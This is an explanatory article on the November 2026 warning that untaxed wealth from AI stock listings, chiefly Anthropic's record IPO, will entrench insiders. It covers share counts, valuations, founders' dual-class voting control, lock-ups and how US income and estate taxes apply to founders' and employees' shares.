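# The warning that untaxed wealth from AI stock listings will entrench billionaire insiders

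## The warning of November 2026 and what it claims

On 19 November 2026, shares in Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. That afternoon, campaigners warned that the extreme wealth from AI listings will "enshrine billionaire insiders" if it goes untaxed. Insiders here are the founders, executives, employees and early investors who held shares before the IPO. The statements appeared in Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026), an article on a progressive US news site. One campaigner said that AI money already "distorts the balance of power in our democracy" and would now have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable".

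Proposals to tax AI wealth predated the listing, and some came from the industry. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, suggested a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). When Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, according to Democracy Now!'s *Anthropic Confidentially Files for IPO, as Sen. Sanders Calls for 50% Tax* (2026). But California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on roughly 200 billionaires to fund health care, about two weeks before the shares began trading. Jacobin's *The Rise of the Billionaire Lobby* (2026) had described the measure before the vote.

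### What an IPO does to a fortune

Before an IPO, a company's shares belong to its founders, staff and private investors, and are slow and difficult to sell. In the offering, the company sells some shares to outside investors at a fixed price and keeps the money, minus the banks' fees. Existing holders sometimes sell shares in the same offering, and that money goes to them. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange, so every share, including the great majority that nobody has sold, has a public price that changes through the day.

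The money a company raises and its valuation are very different numbers. Anthropic set its price at $83 a share, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*. Action Collective's petition *Tell Congress* puts the sum raised at $81 billion, which at that price comes to some 976 million shares. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* (2026) gave the valuation as $2 trillion, so the offering raised about 4% of that figure. Valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of all shares, including those not sold in the offering, and it depends on whether one counts options that staff have not exercised and shares they have not yet earned. Campaigners sometimes blur the two numbers. Planet Over Profit's *STOP THE TECH OLIGARCHS*, the organisers' call to protest at the Nasdaq, describes Anthropic as looking to "raise trillions of dollars".

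Paper wealth is the market value of shares that the owner has not sold. Democracy Now! reported that private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May. An insider who held their shares for the next six months roughly doubled their paper wealth without receiving any money, and could increase it by another 50% by continuing to hold them.

Income and wealth taxes treat such a fortune differently. An imaginary founder might hold one million shares that cost almost nothing and are worth $83 million at the offer price. US income tax generally does not apply to unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold, so the founder owes nothing on the shares in a year without sales. If the founder sells 100,000 shares, the taxable gain is about $8.3 million, and the other $74.7 million remains untaxed. (Shares that staff receive as pay follow other rules.)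 A wealth tax applies to what a person owns, minus debts, whether or not they sell anything. At an illustrative 2% a year, this founder would owe $1.66 million, assuming no other property or debts, and would have to raise the cash. If the share price then fell to $40, the next year's bill would drop to $800,000.

### The tax demand and the other objections

Several groups called for a tax that month, for different reasons. The writer Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer published a column in the *Guardian* on 2 November, the day before California voted. According to EconoTimes' *Klein and Glazer Urge Wealth Taxes and a Block on AI IPOs* (2026), they called for wealth taxes on billionaires, starting in California and New York, and for legal measures to block further technology IPOs. They linked tax loopholes, mergers and public offerings to the concentration of wealth and corporate power.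 Much of their case against listings, though, was about risk. They argued that founders and investors gain when a company goes public, while savers whose retirement accounts hold stocks they didn't choose lose money if the company or its technology fails.

Blocking the IPOs would make the proposed tax on founders somewhat harder to apply. A private company's shares are still wealth, but no exchange sets a price for them, so the state would have to estimate what the founders' shares were worth.

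Action Collective asks Congress for "a federal tax on IPO windfalls or a wealth tax", but gives no rate or threshold. It argues for the tax on grounds of fairness, because data centres get tax breaks and push up electricity prices, and a handful of insiders collect the gains while everyone else carries the risk of a crash. The revenue would pay for protection from market crashes, infrastructure and job training. The argument does not mention influence over AI rules, which matters for judging the tax. A tax that raises a great deal of money would succeed as a fair contribution, but it could still fail to reduce insiders' power, which it would have to do to keep them from writing the rules.

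Other organisations used the listing to raise wider concerns. Oxfam America, part of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, runs a separate petition to tax the super-rich. Its analysis of the listing, *Anthropic IPO Raises Concerns Around Extreme AI Risks*, identified six major risks and questioned Anthropic's corporate oversight. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), ten days before trading began, four policy experts discussed who would gain, who would bear the risks and how the public might share in the wealth.

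None of the speakers Hendrix quotes from the demonstration outside the Nasdaq on the morning of 19 November asked for a tax. Demonstrators from groups including Climate Defiance, the New York City branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and New York Communities for Change held signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI". James Inniss, an organiser with New York Communities for Change, said Anthropic was a threat, "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He called AI a worse bubble than the property market of 2008. Brandon Cuicchi of the health campaign ACT UP New York objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI. Kenny Moll, an activist with the Sunrise Movement, objected to the environmental damage and to AI firms' work with governments on surveillance. Police led away a demonstrator who had sat down at the entrance. The organisers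 later released a statement from one of those arrested, who demanded a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout when the bubble bursts.

The pension worry has a real basis. Many Americans save through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, and much of that money goes into index funds, which buy every stock on a published list called an index. Democracy Now! reported in June that several index providers had changed rules that kept unprofitable companies off their lists, so that newly listed companies such as SpaceX could enter much sooner. Savers would then own these stocks without having chosen them. Stop Funding Billionaires, a campaign that took part in the protest, wants to keep retirement and public money away from the ultrawealthy altogether. The protest organisers overstated the problem when they wrote that retirement funds "will be forced to invest in the IPO", because an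 index fund generally buys a stock when it joins the index, after the offering.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics broadened the same worry, warning of risks to the global financial system, as Common Dreams reported in *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026).

The bubble objection is also in tension with the warning about untaxed wealth. If Anthropic's shares collapse, most of the insiders' paper wealth will disappear, leaving much less to entrench anybody. Both fears can come true only if insiders sell near the top and leave savers with the loss, as Planet Over Profit predicts. But selling would expose the insiders' gains to the existing income tax. The people most likely to escape that tax are those who hold their shares for decades, and they would lose wealth in a crash.

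Safety objections have even less to do with tax, and a billionaire tax would not address them, whatever its rate. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an October opinion piece, argued that a company should not disclose a risk of catastrophe to humanity and then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate that risk or stop deployment. A petition opposed Anthropic's listing on similar grounds on the eve of trading, as Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*.

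### Extreme wealth and democracy

The November warning reflects a broader view that has little to do with AI. Gabriel Zucman, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* that there is a tension between extreme wealth and "the possibility of a well-functioning democracy". He adds that such wealth had seemed to belong to the past after the Second World War. In January, nearly 400 millionaires and billionaires from 24 countries wrote more bluntly that "extreme wealth has led to extreme control" in an open letter asking governments to tax them (Fortune, 2026).

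The argument is that democracy gives each citizen one vote, but a very large fortune lets its owner spend far more than almost anyone else on campaigns, lobbyists and media. The argument applies even if the owner is not greedy and the money was not ill-gotten. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*), but on this view the pledge meets only part of the concern, because the founders still choose where the money goes. The timing also matters, because the new AI fortunes are arriving while governments are still deciding most of the rules for the technology. However, the tension between wealth and democracy is a matter of degree, and the general argument includes no figure at which a fortune becomes too large.

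The main contrary view is that a listing spreads wealth. The conservative outlet The Daily Signal says in *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses* that technology companies are creating thousands of millionaires, with riches that flow "widely and deeply". Others accept that the gains are lopsided but distrust the remedy. The television stock commentator Jim Cramer, for example, expects a backlash against the windfall but fears taxes that reach well beyond the insiders, according to Lange (2026), in *Jim Cramer Warns the Anthropic IPO Windfall Is Going to the Super*.

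### The four claims

Taken apart, the warning consists of four claims:

- Insiders gain extreme wealth from AI listings.
- The law leaves much of that wealth untaxed.
- Wealth buys influence over the rules for AI.
- A tax would prevent this.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the next, and no single kind of evidence covers them all.

The insiders' wealth can mostly be calculated from public filings. A US company going public must disclose its largest shareholders to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and anyone can multiply their holdings by the share price. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites press reports that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had a combined $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average. Most of these people are not billionaires, however. The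 warning is about the few at the top, whose wealth the average doesn't show.

"Untaxed" can mean "not taxed yet" or "never taxed". Tax law determines which meaning applies to founders' stock, employees' stock and stock that the owner gives away. Founders who donate shares avoid tax on the gain and can also deduct the full market value from their income, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. Finding out how often the very rich sell, hold or donate also requires records of the taxes they have paid, compared with a stated measure of income.

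The AI industry's political spending is easier to establish than its influence. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that such spending shapes what officials do once elected. Payment records cannot prove this, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. A better test is whether similar politicians act differently with and without the money. The spending can also backfire. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the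 industry's super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

The claim that a tax would prevent entrenchment is the hardest of the four to support. The $180 million that the whole industry had given in political spending is less than a tenth of one per cent of the $232 billion in shares that Anthropic's employees reportedly hold. A tax that took half of those shares would still leave the employees with more than 600 times what the industry had given. The comparison is rough, since employees are not a political bloc and must sell shares before they can spend them, but it shows that political spending on this scale is small next to the fortunes. Some of the $180 million also came from the companies themselves, and a tax on shareholders would not touch a company's own budget. Marquis (2026), in *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, calls wealth taxes justified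 and overdue, but still expects wealth to go on concentrating in the same few hands until governments confront corporate power directly.

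## Who gained shares and votes in the AI listings

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78. According to its pricing statement (Anthropic, 2026), the company offered 956.4 million new shares and existing holders offered another 23.6 million. At $83, those 980 million shares come to $81.3 billion, the figure most reports gave as the sum raised. About $2 billion of that went to the existing holders who sold.

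The final total was larger because the banks running the sale used an option to buy 147 million more shares, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought $26 billion of stock at the same price. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put the combined total at about $119.5 billion before fees.

More than 98% of the money raised in the listing went to the company, and insiders' gains that week were almost entirely on paper. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, had called the listing a "cashout for Wall Street". If he meant that early holders used the offering to sell out, the figures don't support him.

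### Why the valuations differ

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and rose as high as $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Press reports that day valued the company at from $1.27 trillion to over $2 trillion, and changes in the share price account for only a small part of that range.

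Dividing each valuation by its share price gives the number of shares the reporter counted. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gave valuations of $2.01 trillion at the opening price and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, which both imply about 18 billion shares. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about the same number. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) described that valuation as "fully diluted", which means it includes shares that do not exist yet but that the company may have to issue, mainly to staff.

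Cameron's figure of $1.27 trillion at the close implies about 13.1 billion shares. That is close to the actual number, which the prospectus gave as roughly 13.4 billion after the banks had bought their extra shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Including shares that could still be issued adds about 4.6 billion. Staff options and other awards make up some 2.9 billion of these, and convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, presumably make up part of the rest.

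Mixing the two counts produces errors. Cameron wrote that the valuation had briefly passed $2 trillion before falling to $1.27 trillion. That would be a drop of more than a third, but the share price fell only 13% between the opening and the close. On the narrower count, Anthropic's valuation peaked at about $1.54 trillion.

The choice of share count also affects how much insiders appear to have gained since May, when private investors valued the company at $965 billion. The valuation doubled only if one uses the wider count and the opening-day prices. At the offer price it rose about 55%, and part of that increase was new money that buyers had just paid in.

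### Founders, staff and investors

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares when the company filed in October. Each stake was worth $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83 and $23.3 billion at the first day's close. Together the seven held roughly an eighth of the shares in existence, worth about $139 billion at the offer price. Private funding rounds the year before had probably already made them billionaires.

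Employees held about 1.8 billion options, according to Cameron, who took the numbers from the registration filing. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which here averaged $2.91. At a share price of $83, each option was worth $80.09 on average, and all of them together were worth about $144 billion. Staff also held more than 1.1 billion other share awards, for which they pay nothing, worth about $91 billion. The total is roughly $235 billion, close to the $232 billion that Compton cited from press reports. At the first day's closing price, it was about $277 billion.

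Staff usually earn such awards over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave, so some of the $235 billion was not yet theirs. Former employees may also hold some of the options, so dividing the total by the 5,300 current staff may overstate the average. But the total leaves out shares that staff already owned outright.

Holdings also vary widely around the average of about $44 million. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. These figures come from a model because the company does not publish individual holdings below the top ranks. If the estimates are roughly right, the other 2,500 employees hold at most $25 billion combined, and the richer half of the staff holds about nine-tenths of the total.

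According to a widely shared comparison by an investment firm's chief executive, the Anthropic team was worth more than the bottom third of US households combined (cited in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households*, 2026). A third of US households is roughly 45 million, so the team's $235 billion comes to about $5,000 for each. The comparison holds if the poorest third own less than that on average after subtracting their debts, which is plausible because many of them owe more than they own. But it is a weak measure of how rich Anthropic's staff are, because households that owe more than they own pull the combined total down, so a much smaller fortune could also exceed the wealth of tens of millions of people.

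The largest single holders are companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $160 billion and $147 billion, each more than the combined holding of all seven founders. Amazon had been recording gains on Anthropic well before the listing, including $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. These gains belong to Amazon's and Google's shareholders, who include people saving through index funds as well as some of the world's richest men.

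Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, was also an early investor. It put $435 million into Anthropic, and Cameron reports that the stake is now worth around $7 billion. Kutcher's share of the stake is not public.

Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic also placed 846.8 million shares in its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and no insider owns them.

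### SpaceX and OpenAI

The warning about billionaire insiders fits SpaceX more closely, at least in terms of wealth. Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, went public in June. Common Dreams (2026) reported on the eve of the listing that SpaceX planned to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, and aimed for a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Musk owned 42% of the common stock and also held options.

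At the target valuation, 42% of the company would be worth about $735 billion. The shares may be worth somewhat less, because the valuation may include options that the 42% leaves out. Even so, one man's stake was about five times as large as the combined holdings of Anthropic's seven founders. SpaceX ended its first day at $2.1 trillion and had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by the time Anthropic listed, according to ABC News.

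Oxfam America made much the same argument about the SpaceX listing as campaigners had in November. Nabil Ahmed, its senior director of economic justice, said that "economic inequality begets political inequality" and that a trillion dollars in one man's hands was incompatible with a healthy democracy. No individual at Anthropic holds anywhere near that much. The wealth there is spread among seven founders, thousands of staff and a few very large companies, so it is harder to say whom Anthropic's listing would entrench.

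OpenAI had not yet carried out its planned listing when Anthropic's shares began trading. ABC News called Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public. Until OpenAI lists, the value of its insiders' stakes depends on the prices private investors pay, and outsiders cannot calculate it from a prospectus and a daily share price.

### The share price since, and when insiders may sell

Anthropic's early gains did not last. On the second day, the shares fell back towards the $83 offer price before closing at $88.30, according to MarketWatch, or $88.91, according to Zinner. On 24 November they dropped below the offer price before the market opened (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). They fell as low as $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

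The shares then recovered, closing at $91.88 on Friday 4 December after rising 11% in a single day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Over these two and a half weeks, the value of a founder's 240 million shares ranged from $18.1 billion to $27.6 billion, and it was $22 billion at the 4 December close. Someone who had bought at the opening price on the first day was still down 18% at that close.

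Insiders could not have sold most of their shares at any of these prices. Before an IPO, existing holders usually sign lock-up agreements, in which they promise not to sell for a set period so that a flood of shares does not sink the price. Anthropic's agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, counting those it may still have to issue, and they end in stages. MarketWatch took the dates and the maximum amounts from the prospectus:

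| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December | up to 303 million |
| 5 January | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

More shares are released over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report. The 315 million shares that could be sold on the first day were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, so staff could have cashed out a considerable sum immediately, though outsiders don't know how many did.

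The schedule also affects how much money insiders could raise from their shares. The offering covered only 8.4% of all shares, but trading in them sets the price used to value the rest. Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the MarketWatch analysis, expects the new supply to put downward pressure on the price if holders sell. A founder who sold 240 million shares quickly would almost certainly get less than the quoted price. The paper figures are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what insiders could raise by selling at today's prices, although they can often borrow against their shares instead.

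### Votes without shares

To "entrench" insiders can mean that they stay very rich or that nobody can remove them from control of the company. In most companies wealth and control go together, because each share carries a vote and an owner who sells shares gives up votes. Anthropic's founders have separated the two almost completely.

Anthropic has five classes of stock, as Lichtenberg explains. The public can buy Class A, which carries one vote a share. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N, which has the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. Class F is a single share, which the founders hold through a jointly owned company. It carries 50.1% of the votes in nearly every shareholder decision, however many new shares Anthropic issues, but gives no claim on profits. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%.

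The founders also own Class A shares, so together they have about 61% of the votes. The table shows the main holdings and the votes they carry. Values are at the offer price, and percentages are calculated from the share counts given by Lichtenberg, MarketWatch and Zinner.

| Holder | Shares | Value at $83 | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 1.7 billion Class A, and the Class F share | $139 billion | about 61% |
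| Other holders of Class A from before the IPO | 4.9 billion | $409 billion | about 32% |
| Buyers in the IPO | 1.1 billion Class A | $94 billion | about 7% |
| Amazon | 1.9 billion Class N | $160 billion | none |
| Google | 1.8 billion Class N | $147 billion | none |

Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one will be able to outvote chief executive Dario Amodei and the six others.

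Two rules limit the founders' control. If most of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share has no fixed end date, but it disappears if the number of the seven founders still in the founders' company stays below three for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave, and the remaining three would still have 50.1%.

A founder can also give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F share. Someone with 240 million shares would keep 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. If all seven gave away that much, they would own about 0.25% of all shares and still have a majority of the general vote. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is well within that limit, so they could give up most of their wealth without losing any control over the Class F share.

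This is unusual even among companies that favour their founders. Founders of technology companies more often hold a special class of shares with, say, ten votes each, and lose those votes as they sell. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

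The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's board. The trust holds a single special share, Class T, that lets it elect four of the seven directors, a majority of the board. The founders have enough votes to decide the other three seats. Zinner points out that the listing increased the founders' votes but left the trust's power over the board in place.

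The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit.

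The case for the voting structure rests on Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, acknowledges that the structure could protect long-term research from pressure by ordinary shareholders, who might prefer faster returns. On this view, founders who can't be outvoted are free to delay a product or spend money on safety even when it hurts the share price.

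Ritter's figures offer some financial support for having more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But that may only mean that investors accept fewer votes when a company already looks promising. The figures also don't address the campaigners' complaint, which is about accountability rather than returns.

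Critics reply that the structure protects the founders' judgement whether or not it is good. Popular AI also warns that it lets a small group decide on safety, access and acceptable uses for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration filing, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a weaker check than one would expect from its four board seats. The trust's power would grow once enough founders leave, but Mowshowitz regards it as a body for good corporate governance with no particular focus on AI safety. The Roosevelt Institute asked its four experts which single change to Anthropic's structure or public ownership would most improve accountability.

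Control of Anthropic matters to the November warning because a tax on shareholders does not reduce the company's political budget. The people who control the company can direct that money regardless of what they personally own. Even a tax paid in shares would transfer only their Class A votes, and each founder could lose nearly all of their Class A shares before losing their say over the 50.1%.

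## How US law taxes shares in a newly listed company

An IPO creates no income tax bill for a founder who keeps their shares, because the tax generally applies to a gain only when the owner realises it, usually by selling the asset. The taxable amount is the sale price minus the basis, which is normally what the owner paid.

The practical case for the realisation rule is that a sale establishes what an asset is worth and gives the owner cash to pay the tax. Listed stock already has a price, but the owner may still lack the cash. In 1920 the Supreme Court held in *Eisner v. Macomber* that a dividend paid in a company's own stock was not income, because the shareholder had received nothing separate from the original investment. The Court has not settled whether the Constitution always requires realisation, and it decided *Moore v. United States* in 2024 on narrower grounds. Congress already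 makes exceptions to the rule. Securities dealers, for example, pay tax each year on the change in value of what they hold.

### Tax on each kind of holding

Most staff will eventually be taxed on the untaxed wealth in their shares, but founders may never be, because the two groups got their shares in different ways.

| Holding | When income tax normally applies | Top federal rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
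| Founders' stock | on sale | 23.8% |
| Restricted stock units | when the shares vest and the company delivers them | 37%, plus 2.35% for Medicare |
| Nonqualified stock options | when the employee exercises them | 37%, plus 2.35% for Medicare |
| Incentive stock options | on sale, if the employee has held the shares long enough | 23.8% |
| Individual investors' shares | on sale | 23.8% |

The 37% rate applies to taxable income above $640,600 for a single person, or $768,700 for a married couple. The lower rate, 23.8%, applies to gains on assets held for more than a year. It combines a 20% tax on long-term gains, which starts at $545,500 for a single person, with a 3.8% tax on investment income. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models*, Congress's analysts class the reduced rates on long-term gains as a tax expenditure,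 meaning revenue lost through a special provision. California taxes wages and gains at the same rates, up to 13.3% on income above $1 million.

Founders usually buy their shares when they set up the company, for almost nothing. If the shares vest over several years, a founder has 30 days after receiving them to choose to pay tax on their value when received. The bill is tiny, and all later growth counts as capital gain.

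Staff who join later mostly get stock units or options, and many at Anthropic and SpaceX hold more than one kind, according to Phaneuf's *The Employee's Guide to IPO Tax Planning*. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions. The share's full value counts as wages when the company delivers it and the employee no longer risks forfeiting it, according to the tax firm Andersen's *Withholding Taxes, Reporting and Penalties on Equity Compensation* (2023).

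The vesting conditions determine whether employees' shares become taxable at the IPO. Most start-ups require both a period of employment and an event such as a listing, so years of stock pay can become taxable on one day. Many SpaceX employees had to meet only the employment condition and had been paying tax on their shares for years before the company went public, according to The Next Web's *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (2026). Taxing shares in a private company requires an estimate of their price, and the accounting firm KPMG warns that employers must be ready to defend it because the legal presumption that protects standard valuations of options doesn't extend to stock units.

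The tax on an employee's stock options depends on their type. With a nonqualified option, the gap between the exercise price and the market price counts as wages when the employee exercises. An employee who exercised 100,000 nonqualified options at Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91, when the shares stood at $83, would have about $8 million in extra wages. An incentive option brings no regular income tax at exercise. If the employee keeps the shares for at least a year after exercising and two years after the grant, the entire gain qualifies for the long-term capital gains rate, according to *ISO vs NSO*, a guide from the equity-management company EquityList.

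Congress limited this benefit to $100,000 of stock a year per employee, valued when the company granted the option. At $2.91 a share, the limit covers about 34,000 options, which were worth about $2.75 million at Anthropic's offer price. Exercising them can trigger the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that includes the paper gain and taxes it at up to 28%. An employee on a $400,000 salary who exercised all 34,000 and sold nothing could owe roughly $750,000. They would need the cash to pay this upfront, though they could recover some or all of it as a credit in later years.

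The tax on outside investors' gains depends on the type of investor. A venture fund such as Ashton Kutcher's Sound Ventures generally pays no income tax itself, but its partners owe tax on their portions of the gain when the fund sells. Amazon and Google would owe the regular 21% corporate tax on gains from selling their stakes. Pension funds and most foreign investors generally owe no US income tax on such gains, even when they sell. Most university endowments are also exempt, but the richest private universities pay an excise tax on their investment income, including gains, at rates of up to 8% from 2026.

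One exclusion that seems meant for start-up founders lets owners of "qualified small business stock" avoid federal tax on part of their gain. For stock issued before 5 July 2025, the company's gross assets must have been no more than $50 million when it issued the shares, and the owner must hold them for more than five years. The exclusion is capped at $10 million or ten times the owner's basis, whichever is greater. For newer stock, the asset limit is $75 million, the $10 million figure rises to $15 million, and a partial exclusion is available after three years.

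AI labs outgrow these limits almost immediately. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, so probably only the shares it issued before then could qualify. A founder who did qualify would save about $2.4 million in federal tax, which is trivial against a $20 billion stake. The exclusion matters far more to people with small early holdings. Shareholders can also multiply it by giving shares to family members and some trusts, each of which gets its own exclusion. California does not recognise the exclusion.

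### A founder and an employee

Suppose an employee has $10 million of restricted stock units that vest at the IPO, or about 120,000 shares at $83 each. The employee is single, lives in California and has a salary of $400,000. That salary is near the top of the range Anthropic advertised for staff software engineers in August, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

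The vesting adds $10 million to the employee's wages for the year. Federal income tax on it is about $3.69 million, because a small part falls in the 35% bracket and the rest in the 37% bracket. Medicare tax adds $235,000, and California income tax adds roughly $1.32 million. The total is about $5.25 million, or a little over half of the $10 million, not counting a small state charge for disability insurance.

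The employee owes this tax whether or not they sell. Companies usually withhold some of the shares and pay most of the tax directly, so the employee would end up with stock worth about $4.75 million. If the share price then fell, the tax would stay the same. If the employee sold the remaining shares at a loss, they could use the loss to offset any capital gains, but could deduct only $3,000 a year of what was left from wages.

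A founder who has $20 billion of stock with a basis near zero, and who sells none of it that year, owes income tax on any salary but nothing on the shares. The employee, whose holding is one two-thousandth the size, pays $5.25 million.

If the founder sold 1% of the stake for $200 million, they would owe about $47.6 million in federal tax and $26.6 million in California tax. The combined rate would be 37%, below the employee's 52%, and the other $19.8 billion of stock would remain untaxed.

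The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the employee has received pay for work, while the founder holds an investment that could still collapse. After vesting, the employee is also taxed like the founder, since any rise above $83 is a capital gain that isn't taxed until the employee sells. But for someone whose shares cost nothing, tax is deferred on almost the entire fortune.

### Hold, borrow and leave the shares to heirs

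A founder who never sells the shares never pays capital gains tax on them. Critics call this strategy "buy, borrow, die", and The Next Web describes it as the biggest structural source of lost revenue in California's expected tax windfall.

The founder first holds the shares, which postpones the tax, and then borrows against them to pay for houses, political donations or new companies. The loan is not income because the borrower has to repay it.

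Suppose the founder wants $200 million to spend. To raise it by selling stock, the founder would have to sell about $318 million worth and pay $118 million of that in federal and California tax. Borrowing it at an illustrative 6% would cost $12 million a year in interest. The total interest would take almost ten years to match the tax, and in the meantime the founder would keep all the shares.

Borrowing against shares is risky, however, because the lender can demand more collateral or sell the pledged shares if the price drops sharply. A forced sale would realise the gain when the price is low. Lock-up agreements also commonly stop insiders from pledging shares in the first months after a listing. Borrowing makes financial sense mainly when the stock grows faster than the interest accumulates. The Next Web reports that Elon Musk has borrowed against billions of dollars of Tesla shares, and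 that advisers now sell the same technique to ordinary employees. Tax records would be needed to establish how much billionaires borrow in practice.

The last step comes when the owner dies and heirs take over the shares with a basis equal to their market value that day. If the founder's children inherit the $20 billion stake and sell it immediately, they have no taxable gain. They can repay the loan from the proceeds, and nobody ever pays income tax on the $20 billion of growth. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation lists this exclusion as a tax expenditure. It does not list the deferral during the owner's life, because it treats taxing gains only when they are realised as part of the normal income tax.

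The reset does not cover pay that someone had earned but not yet been taxed on at death, so heirs who exercise a nonqualified option still receive ordinary income. Founders and early investors get the full benefit because they own their shares outright.

### The estate tax and how trusts reduce it

The phrase "buy, borrow, die" leaves out the estate tax. In 2026 the federal government taxes estates at 40% above an exemption of $15 million, or $30 million for a married couple. California has no estate tax. The estate of an unmarried founder who died with $20 billion, no debts and no estate planning would owe about $8 billion in federal tax.

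The estate tax also reduces the value of the basis reset. If the same founder had sold everything just before dying, they would have owed about $4.8 billion in federal income tax. That would have left a smaller estate, which would have owed about $6.1 billion in estate tax, for a total of roughly $10.9 billion. The reset therefore saves this family about $2.9 billion rather than the full $4.8 billion.

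The gain can therefore escape income tax permanently but still face the heavier estate tax when the owner dies. Whether it does depends on planning. Anything left to a spouse who is a US citizen is exempt until the spouse dies, and anything left to charity is permanently exempt. Owners usually use trusts to reduce or avoid the tax on the rest.

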